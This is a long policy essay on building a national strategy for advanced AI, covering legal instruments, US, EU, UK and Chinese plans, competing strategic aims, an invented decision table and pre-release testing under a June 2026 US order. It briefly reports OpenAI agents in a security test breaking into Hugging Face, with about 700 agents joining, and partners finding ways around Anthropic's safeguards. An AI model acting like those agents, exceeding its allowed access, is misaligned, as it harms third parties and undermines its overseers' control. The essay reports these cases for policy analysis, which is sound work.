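# How to Write a National Strategy for Advanced AI: Its Components and the Legal Tools to Carry It Out

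## What a national AI strategy is and what governments have written so far

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from artificial intelligence and which laws, funds and institutions it will use to get it. Canada and China were among the first to publish one, in 2017, and by 2025 more than 60 countries had done so, according to *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025). The early documents dealt mostly with research and industry. Between 2018 and 2020 governments added ethics, job training and the use of AI in public services. Since 2021 they have written more about risk and given more detail on how they will carry out their plans.

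A strategy for the most advanced AI systems is harder to write than one for AI in general. A handful of companies build these systems, which may eventually outperform people at most intellectual work.

### The systems in question

A modern AI model is built around its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model. A copy works as well as the original, so nobody can undo a theft or take back an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone may download. The compute for training and running AI comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute is easier to control than weights because chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop.

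A frontier model is a general-purpose model about as capable as the most advanced in existence, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, still describes it as hypothetical.

As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. Models now work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis,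 a problem open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents had been assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and that they completed an estimated 46% of these without help in October, up from 23% in March. Companies have had less success containing such agents. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

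### A disputed name

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. For now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, because the order uses the definition of AI already in title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" affecting real or virtual environments, which would include a program that suggests films.

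Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Kratsios was to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline was 28 November, but no draft seems to have become public by 6 December. Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes a duty to submit legislative language but doesn't mention a duty to publish it.

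Both terms are currently in use. Giella found both on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, its initiative on AI supply chains. Giella also found "AI" in six of the 12 project titles in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense.

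This is a practical problem for anyone drafting a strategy. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (ABC News, 2026, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*). As the industry uses the term, such a ban covers systems that may not exist yet, but under the September order's definition, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover even the film recommender. Any measure that a government plans to start "when superintelligence arrives" would, under the order's definition, have started long ago. A strategy therefore needs its own definition of the systems it covers, which should stay fixed when the official vocabulary changes. Preferably, that definition should rest on something testers can measure, such as what a model can do or how much compute was used to train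 it.

### The five parts of a strategy

A full strategy has five parts:

1. An aim, specific enough that two policies can be compared by how well they serve it.
2. Assumptions about how AI will develop, for instance how fast, and how far behind the leaders other countries will be.
3. Components, the areas of work that follow from the aim, such as testing models or protecting their weights.
4. For each component, an instrument (the legal or administrative means of carrying it out), a body responsible for it and a budget.
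5. Conditions for revising the whole, written down before they arise.

Many government plans have the third part and pieces of the fourth, which makes them lists of actions. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. On a list of actions, that item would be complete. But the Wilson Center noted in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) that the public record does not yet show how agencies use the findings when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

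In a strategy, the same evaluations would serve a stated aim, such as keeping federal agencies from depending on models with hidden weaknesses. The strategy would also state its assumptions, for example that open-weight models will stay some months behind the best closed ones. A contract condition could then bar agencies from buying any product that runs on a model that failed CAISI's tests. The General Services Administration, which negotiates federal purchases, would have a stated budget to enforce the condition. The strategy would also name the finding that would overturn the assumption, such as an open-weight model that equals the best closed ones at breaking into networks. A purchasing rule would not stop criminals from downloading that model, so the money should then move to network defence.

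Azin and Zandhessami compared the objectives, forecasting methods and policy instruments in a set of national AI strategies. They found strong links between the goal of economic competitiveness and funding for innovation, but the regulation was often poorly matched to the ethical objectives it was meant to serve. They give their sample size only as "15-20" strategies, so the pattern is plausible but not well measured.

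### The kinds of instrument

Instruments differ in how far they let a government compel an unwilling company. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using US law for the details.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Companies that sign | A company can usually leave without penalty |
| Funding or contract condition | Whoever takes the money | A company can turn the money down |
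| Executive order | Agencies and officials, not companies | The next president can revoke it |
| Regulation | Everyone in the class it describes | It needs a statute behind it, and usually months of public comment |
| Order to a single company | The company it names | It needs a statute behind it, and rivals stay free |
| Statute | Everyone it describes, agencies included | Passing one is slow and takes a legislative majority |
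| Emergency power | Whoever the emergency law covers, at once | It usually needs a declared emergency, and courts may strike down its use |

The Trump administration has mostly preferred the voluntary tools at the top of the table. When the White House presented an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The executive order of June 2026 also sets up a voluntary framework for reviewing models and rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

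Conditions on federal money reach further than they may seem to, because so many organisations want it. Under a 2024 framework, laboratories with federal life-science funding must order synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest that they screen for dangerous requests. In July 2025 Trump barred the government from using AI models with ideological biases, which the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists as an achievement. Neither measure affects a firm that sells only to private customers.

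Executive orders are more limited than news readers often assume. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry on one of Trump's AI orders defines them as directives to officials within the executive branch. A typical provision of the June order (text in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) gives the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to prioritise the cyber defence of national security systems. An order binds a company only where a statute already gives the president or an agency power over that company. Orders are also easy to undo. According to the same White House fact sheet, Trump eliminated the Biden administration's AI policies immediately on returning to office.

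Regulations can last longer. According to the Wilson Center, the Biden administration's export controls on advanced chips, which require a government licence before certain goods can be sent abroad, were still in place without major revision as of August 2026. An order to a single company is quicker and narrower. In June 2026 the US government put a temporary export control on Anthropic's newest system, limiting access for non-US persons, after the company's partners reported ways around the system's safeguards.

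Only a statute can create a new power, and in the United States only Congress can provide the money. So in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws. The EU already has such a statute, the AI Act of 2024. Emergency powers also come from statutes, which lawmakers passed earlier and wrote in general terms. The main American example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. It allows fast action against a foreign threat but is a poor basis for permanent domestic rules.

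### The documents so far

The main US document is America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. Trump had commissioned it that January with an order (Federal Register, 2025) that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The plan makes 103 recommendations under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Kratsios (2026), testifying to a House committee, summarized them as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

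The Wilson Center checked the recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven with a completed output, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources, and some of that work may be secret. The Center calls this significant progress, and it is a lot of activity for one year. But "completed" here means that an agency has issued something, and most of the evidence consists of guidance, requests for information, task forces and programme announcements. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for a first round of data centres, but the Center found no finished data centre or delivered power that it could credit to the plan. The Commerce Department had 78 applications for its AI export programme but had not publicly named any priority package. For biosecurity, the plan requested a government-wide mechanism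 to enforce DNA screening, and the Center found no new one. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by publishing a document, and the least on those that required construction, new money from Congress or the consent of companies and foreign governments.

Judged by the five parts, the plan has a clear aim and many components, and it usually names an agency for each. Its main premise is that countries are rivals, and that the one with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect the benefits. It gives much less detail on how capable AI will become and when. It also attaches no budget to its recommendations and names no event that would lead the government to change course.

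The EU covers risk in the AI Act and growth in the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. The Commission wants to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres for training frontier models. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 adds about €1 billion to get companies and public services to use AI.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government, was published in January 2025 and makes 50 recommendations. Ministers promised to take all of them forward, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for research by 2030. The plan is mainly about economic growth. Testing for dangerous capabilities is the job of the AI Security Institute, a government body that worked with CAISI on a preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities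 of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

In 2017, China's State Council set the aim of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on use, calling for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Dated targets let officials check whether they are on schedule, but give no guidance on how to respond if the technology develops unexpectedly.

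Mazarr and Agachi (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, accept in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the Action Plan covers the short- and medium-term steps needed to preserve American advantages in AI. But they argue that "relatively little attention" goes to a comprehensive national strategy to prepare the country for economic and geopolitical upheaval, up to and including superintelligence. They sketch six model strategies as a start.

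Since Mazarr and Agachi wrote in November 2025, the federal government has made the request to Congress and issued the June order and two presidential memoranda on national security. In October 2026 it also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal effort, which ABC News reported in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). None of these is obviously the comprehensive strategy that Mazarr and Agachi had in mind.

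The Wilson Center praises the Action Plan for avoiding "vague future modelling" and setting near-term goals that the government could carry out. This is partly right, because nobody could have audited the plan's 103 recommendations if they had been predictions. But a government can keep every checkable recommendation and also state how fast it expects AI to advance and what it will do differently if that forecast is wrong.

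## Choosing an aim and planning for several futures

The executive order behind America's AI Action Plan made dominance the national aim, but a government could reasonably choose another. Strategists have proposed at least four aims for a country facing advanced AI: reaching superintelligence first, stopping any country from reaching it alone, spreading AI through the economy faster than rivals do, and suffering less harm from AI accidents than rivals do. Some measures, such as guarding model weights, serve all four. The aims conflict mainly over how much to spend on the next generation of models and how fast to build it.

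### Racing, and stopping others from winning

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin sums up Washington's case for a race. In this account, the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whoever builds it first would win a permanent strategic advantage, so the United States should go as fast as it can and deny China chips and technology. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but doubts key parts of the argument. Sarah Kreps offers a different reason for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable.

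Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study such a race and concluded that it is self-defeating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they expect it to raise the risk of war between great powers, undermine liberal democracy, and make loss of control more likely. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. A simpler problem is that if the prize is as large as the racers believe, their rivals have a strong reason to stop them from winning it.

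Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy around that problem in 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their plan has three parts:

- **Nonproliferation** would keep advanced chips and dangerous capabilities from spreading, above all to terrorists.
- **Competitiveness** would make sure that other countries do not get to superintelligence first.
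- **Deterrence** would rest on threats to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give one state a monopoly.

All this assumes that at some point one state will be about to gain an overwhelming lead, which Mazarr doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, over a longer time than some advocates suggest, and very unevenly across fields. In biology, for example, he thinks causes interact in ways too complex for intelligence alone to bring quick results. Without a clear threshold, neither side would know when to act against the other, and a standing threat to do so would keep both ready to act at the slightest provocation. His alternative centres on building a society that can withstand AI-related shocks. It also includes promises of restraint, better intelligence about foreign projects and enough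 investment to avoid falling decisively behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already answered earlier critics who made similar points. They argue that once machines do all the work of AI research, a lead of months could become overwhelming. Most of the leading companies are planning for that, and a state cannot base its security on the hope that they are wrong. They also argue that the temptation to attack comes from the race and would exist without their plan, so a government that rejects deterrence would still have to deal with frightened rivals. That is a fair answer about the danger, but Mazarr's doubt is about timing, and only evidence on how suddenly AI improves can settle it.

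### Winning by adoption or endurance

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the United States is preparing for the wrong AI race. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he contrasts a sprint to AGI, which its believers expect to end within a few years, with a marathon of "diffusion", the spread of AI through the economy.

His evidence is mostly historical. In ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding credits Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution to the gradual mechanisation of its whole economy, and he thinks cotton, the fast-growing new industry, gets too much attention. CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* adds the example of the early car. French and German firms had the best engineering, but roads were few and Daimler made less than one vehicle per worker, so cars stayed expensive and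 sold to a niche. The distinction also changes how strong a rival looks. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that China is far from being a scientific and technological superpower when judged by its capacity to adopt inventions.

But the historical cases may be a poor guide if AI can do research and improve itself, which steam engines could not. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that even a narrow lead on the way to superintelligence could prove decisive, which would justify massive investment at the frontier. Ding's side can reply that a country still has to turn a superior model into wealth or power. Mazarr notes that scientific discoveries need validation and that factories need time to produce goods.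 This reply works well for medicine and manufacturing but is much weaker for hacking, where a new ability can be used without building anything in a factory.

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) agrees that AI competition is a marathon, and he wants governments to maximise net benefit, which is the gain from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He bases this on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts depend tightly on one another, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting AI agents into such systems. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five of the firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

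A country that gets advanced AI late could still come out ahead if it loses less to incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader gains 10 a year and loses 4 to incidents, while a follower starts two years later, gains 8 a year and loses 1. The leader nets 6 a year and the follower 7. The follower would draw level 14 years after the leader began, but by then the leader may have used its advantage to stop anyone from catching up.

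Jackson limits the claim to futures between abundance and catastrophe. He also argues that resilience becomes more valuable as incidents become more serious and spread more easily. This is plausible, but his four scenarios are hypothetical and assume the size of the costs, so they can show only that resilience might decide the contest. In any case, adoption and resilience are the most practical of the four aims for a country without leading AI developers, because they depend more on how people use AI than on who built it.

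### Six aims for one country

Mazarr and Agachi's six model strategies cover most of this ground and include some aims that have little to do with rivals. The table is based on *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary that ChatGPT wrote for the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, so the details may differ from RAND's text.

| Strategy | Goal | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Technology leadership | Stay ahead in models and chips | Dependence on private capital; open models erode the lead |
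| Diffusion at home | Upgrade every sector with AI | Disrupted workers and hesitant officials slow adoption |
| Global network | Make the US the hub for chips, cloud services and data centres | Foreign backlash; subsidised Chinese alternatives |
| Safety and alignment | Reduce catastrophic risks, partly by licensing models | Slower innovation; other countries ignore the rules |
| Benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health care and education | Inequality and distrust |
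| Benefits for the world | Use AI for development, health and climate | Tight budgets; China may win over poorer countries |

(Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend.)

A government cannot maximise all six. Licensing slows the companies that technology leadership depends on, and money spent on foreign development cannot be spent on retraining Americans. According to the summary, no single strategy is enough, and a government should set clear goals but stay flexible about the means. That is sensible, but someone must still decide which goal takes priority when two conflict.

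A government can postpone the decision more easily if it starts with what Mazarr and Agachi call no-regret steps, which are worth taking whichever strategy turns out to be right. Several steps that Mazarr recommends in RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* seem to fit, including building AI expertise in the public sector, teaching AI skills across society and reforming institutions to reduce bureaucracy. Sullivan and Feldman similarly say that computing power, basic research, talent, manufacturing, energy and allies would matter in most of the futures they consider.

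"No regret" is a high standard, since almost every policy costs something. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, settle for "low-regret" and give five tests. A measure should:

1. target only the kinds of AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never arrives;
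4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

They think, for example, that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, should have a budget of at least $84 million a year. This would give the government people who understand frontier models, which would be useful whether AI progress turned out fast or slow.

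### Companies, supervision or a state project

Whatever the aim, a government has to decide who builds the systems. It can leave development to companies, supervise them, or run a project of its own.

Companies bring competition and their own money. Sullivan and Feldman think America's strength has always been steering a decentralised system with a mix of tools, not central planning. But they also see many leading companies betting on superintelligence and neglecting safe deployment. Competition makes it hard for any of them to change course. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly thought a slowdown might become necessary, but that no lab could slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, and executives including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July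 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. This request for outside help makes it hard to argue that the market will set a safe pace by itself.

Under supervision, companies keep building AI while the government watches and sets conditions. Fist and colleagues would place CAISI staff inside the companies and have CAISI write guidelines, in advance, on how much risk is unacceptable when AI does AI research. Crossing that threshold would trigger consideration of moving people and computing power to safer work. The supervisor is the main weakness of this approach, because the same report finds that the US government lacks institutions with the resources to keep up.

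The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a state project to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes the fullest security case for a state project, drawing on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. It concludes that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. If so, a private breakthrough might strengthen China before it strengthened the United States, and there is no lead to protect until somebody secures the labs. Harris and Harris also want a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. Their evidence on espionage comes largely from unnamed insiders and is hard to check, but the weaknesses they describe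 are plausible.

Their investigation also provides much of the case against such a project. American data centres rely on Chinese components, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving those supply chains would take years. Many of the best researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals, whom a secret project would probably exclude. A project would also concentrate power in ways that existing checks and balances were not designed to handle. Nationalising the work would not solve the technical problem of controlling the resulting AI.

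Sullivan and Feldman ask when a new Manhattan Project would be worthwhile. They combine three questions (whether superintelligence is within reach, whether breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing) into eight possible worlds. They raise the project as an option in the world where all three answers are yes. If China is not racing, they see no likely need for one. If copying is easy, a single national champion adds little security, because rivals will soon have whatever it builds. Even in the most favourable case, they leave open whether one organisation or several competing labs would do better. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, favours several parallel government "moonshots", arguing that they would be affordable because AGI is not purely a matter of hardware. That argument looks weaker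 now that, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, frontier development takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no side on whether such a project should exist but describes what a safer one would need. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block the training of new models. Staff as well as leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The project would keep checking whether it was on course to control systems smarter than people, and would stay willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it was not. This last condition may be the hardest to meet, because an organisation created to build AGI first will struggle to conclude that it should stop.

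Supervision keeps the other two choices open. Officials who already understand the labs can later relax the rules or take over the work. Dissolving a state project and recreating a competitive industry would be much harder.

### Three things nobody knows

RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government after somebody develops AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one of them, the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. So people with the same information about the event can recommend different policies because they make different assumptions about the technology. Three of these assumptions account for most of the differences in what they recommend.

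**How fast will AI improve?** If progress is slow, a crash programme wastes money that could have gone into adoption. Retraining workers gradually over ten years will take too long if progress is fast.

**Can anyone control very advanced systems?** If not, winning the race means being the first to have an accident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, September 2026). Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. A government would be unwise to assume either extreme.

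**How long does a lead last?** Rivals can catch up by stealing weights or by distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. A whole industry of chips, data centres and experienced engineers is harder to copy. The answer also depends on the first question. A six-month lead means little while progress is slow but could matter a great deal if machines did a decade's worth of research in that time.

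Forecasters still disagree widely about the first of these. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs expect larger models and more computing power to keep bringing predictable gains, which could lead to superintelligence within three to five years. These leaders know the technology best, but they also raise money on that expectation. Mazarr's gradual path would probably take longer, though he puts no date on it. The difference matters for policy because a chip factory that takes five years to build could open after the decisive period if the lab leaders are right, but in time if Mazarr is.

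Much of the uncertainty is about how far AI will speed up its own development. Lab employees called this "hard to predict" in their July statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE. Fist and colleagues see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much faster AI would then improve. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. A government can pass new laws if this takes years, but must mostly rely on its existing powers if it takes months.

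More research will narrow these disagreements, though perhaps not before governments have to act. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that nobody can know AI's exact path, and that leaders should prepare now for disruptive events this decade whether or not they expect them. Sullivan and Feldman, as summarised by UDLAP, a Mexican university, suggest choosing the future that seems most likely as a base case, then testing each policy against more dangerous ones.

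### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is considering three futures. It gives a probability of 0.5 to slow progress, 0.4 to fast progress with results people can control, and 0.1 to fast progress with results they cannot control.

It compares four policies: racing to the frontier, adopting AI broadly, going slowly, and adopting AI with a hedge. A hedge is a measure that costs something now and limits the damage if the main assumptions prove wrong. Here it might consist of emergency plans, trained response teams, and backup systems for electricity and payments. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

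| Policy | Slow (0.5) | Fast, controllable (0.4) | Fast, uncontrollable (0.1) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 6 | 10 | −20 | 5.0 | 22 |
| Broad adoption | 8 | 6 | −10 | 5.4 | 12 |
| Going slowly | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 6 |
| Adoption with a hedge | 7 | 5 | −3 | 5.2 | 5 |

A policy's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of that future. For broad adoption this is 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.4, the highest of the four policies. Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. In the third future the best payoff is 2, from going slowly, so broad adoption, at −10, has a regret of 12.

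The hedge lowers the expected value slightly, from 5.4 to 5.2, and cuts the largest regret from 12 to 5. It scores one point lower in either of the first two futures and seven points higher in the third. If p is the probability of the third future, the hedge raises the expected value when 7p is greater than 1 − p, or p is above 12.5%. The assumed 10% falls short of that, but a cautious government might choose the hedge anyway, as people buy fire insurance.

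The other rankings are also sensitive to the probabilities. If about seven percentage points of probability shift from the slow future to the fast, controllable one, racing ranks above broad adoption. Two officials could agree on every payoff in the table and still recommend opposite policies because one is slightly more optimistic about the technology.

The payoffs are even less reliable. A payoff of −20 is hard to interpret when the event might be anything from a long blackout to the end of human control. If all the negative payoffs were ten times as large, going slowly would have the highest expected value, at 3.3 compared with 2.5 for adoption with a hedge. A single national total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A policy could score 8 by making a few companies very rich while many workers lost their jobs.

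The table also treats the future as a matter of luck, but other governments will respond to what this one does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between players who react to each other. When the models include cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment, conditions for cooperation can appear. A government's choice can also change the probabilities in the table. Racing may be worse than its row suggests, because it might lead China to race as well, leaving both countries less time for safety work and making the third future more likely.

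The table leaves out how long a lead lasts, though racing could hardly be worth 10 if rivals copied the winner within weeks. It also treats the decision as final, but governments can change course when they learn more, as long as they have not closed off the alternatives. A hedge that keeps those alternatives open is therefore worth more than the table shows, and an irreversible policy is worth less.

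## Learning what developers have built before it is released

A government cannot tell whether AI is progressing slowly or quickly unless it knows what a few companies have already built. Officials who first hear of a model on launch day have no time to fix vulnerable networks or raise objections.

### What officials need to know

The useful information is of five kinds:

- **Training runs:** who is training a large model, where, and with how much compute. This gives the earliest warning, before there is a model to test.
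- **Capabilities:** what the finished model can do for a skilled user, including with its safeguards removed. A model that refuses to write malware for the public may still write it for a thief.
- **Security:** how well the company protects the weights from outsiders and from its own staff.
- **Internal use:** what the company does with the model before release. This matters most if AI speeds up AI research, because the largest effects could then come from a model that nobody outside has seen.
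- **Incidents:** thefts, break-ins and cases in which a model acted against instructions.

Testing before a launch mainly covers capabilities. Under a rule that only requires notice of launches, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Designing a scheme

A government first has to decide which models to cover. The usual measure is training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' client guide *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties at a tenth of that. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach 10²⁶, and a data centre with 100,000 such chips would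 take about a month.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods and distillation can produce the same abilities with less compute. A threshold based on capabilities is closer to what officials care about, but they can apply it only once there is a model to test. A sensible scheme could require notice from developers whose compute use is above a threshold, then use test results to choose which models get more scrutiny.

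The timing of the notice involves a similar trade-off. A company could notify the government when training starts, when its staff begin using the model, or shortly before release. Early notice gives the government more time to prepare but less information about what the model can do.

Companies know their own models best, but they have a commercial reason to give them passing results. If the government can hire testers, they can use secret knowledge of real attacks. Independent firms add testing capacity, although the developer whose model they are testing often pays them.

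Some secrecy is necessary, because published test questions can end up in training data and published weaknesses help attackers. There is much less reason to hide which companies the scheme covers, how long testers get, or how many models they have examined.

Officials should also decide in advance how to respond to a bad test result. They could ask for a fix and a second test, limit the first release to network defenders, or try to stop the release. Without a plan, they will have to improvise in the last days before a launch, when the company may already have announced the date.

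### The June 2026 order, step by step

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made some of these choices for the United States. As Latham & Watkins describe them, its access provisions work like this:

1. Three departments develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations. They are the Treasury, the War Department (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through its cyber-defence agency, CISA). The order gave them 60 days, until 1 August.
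2. The same departments choose the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches that level.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
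5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.
6. A final clause rules out reading any of this as a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The 30 days in the fourth step count back from a model's release to partners, not to the public, according to the clause quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, so three days of access would fit the wording. An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

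The White House fact sheet presents the benchmark as a way for companies to assess their own models, but because the threshold is secret, a company may not know how its model compares until it talks to the government. This gives developers a reason to make contact early, which may be intended. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat similar models alike.

A more serious weakness is that the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking might not be covered. The order also sets no consequence for a bad result. But the government can apply pressure in other ways, as it showed later that month when it put an export control on Anthropic's newest system.

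### A finished framework that the public has not seen

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, also due by 1 August. On 3 August White House officials confirmed that the framework was complete, but they would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House the next day to review the framework. 高 (2026) adds in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the "complete" framework may not have been finished. The national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together, with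 no single agency or official in charge. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Two people at the meeting told reporters that the government would not, for now, test open-weight models under the framework. クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), a Japanese technology column, calls this a strange place to draw the line. It is, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testing before release is worth more for these models than for closed ones. A voluntary American scheme was never likely to reach the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, which is a practical reason for the exemption, but it does not explain leaving out American models.

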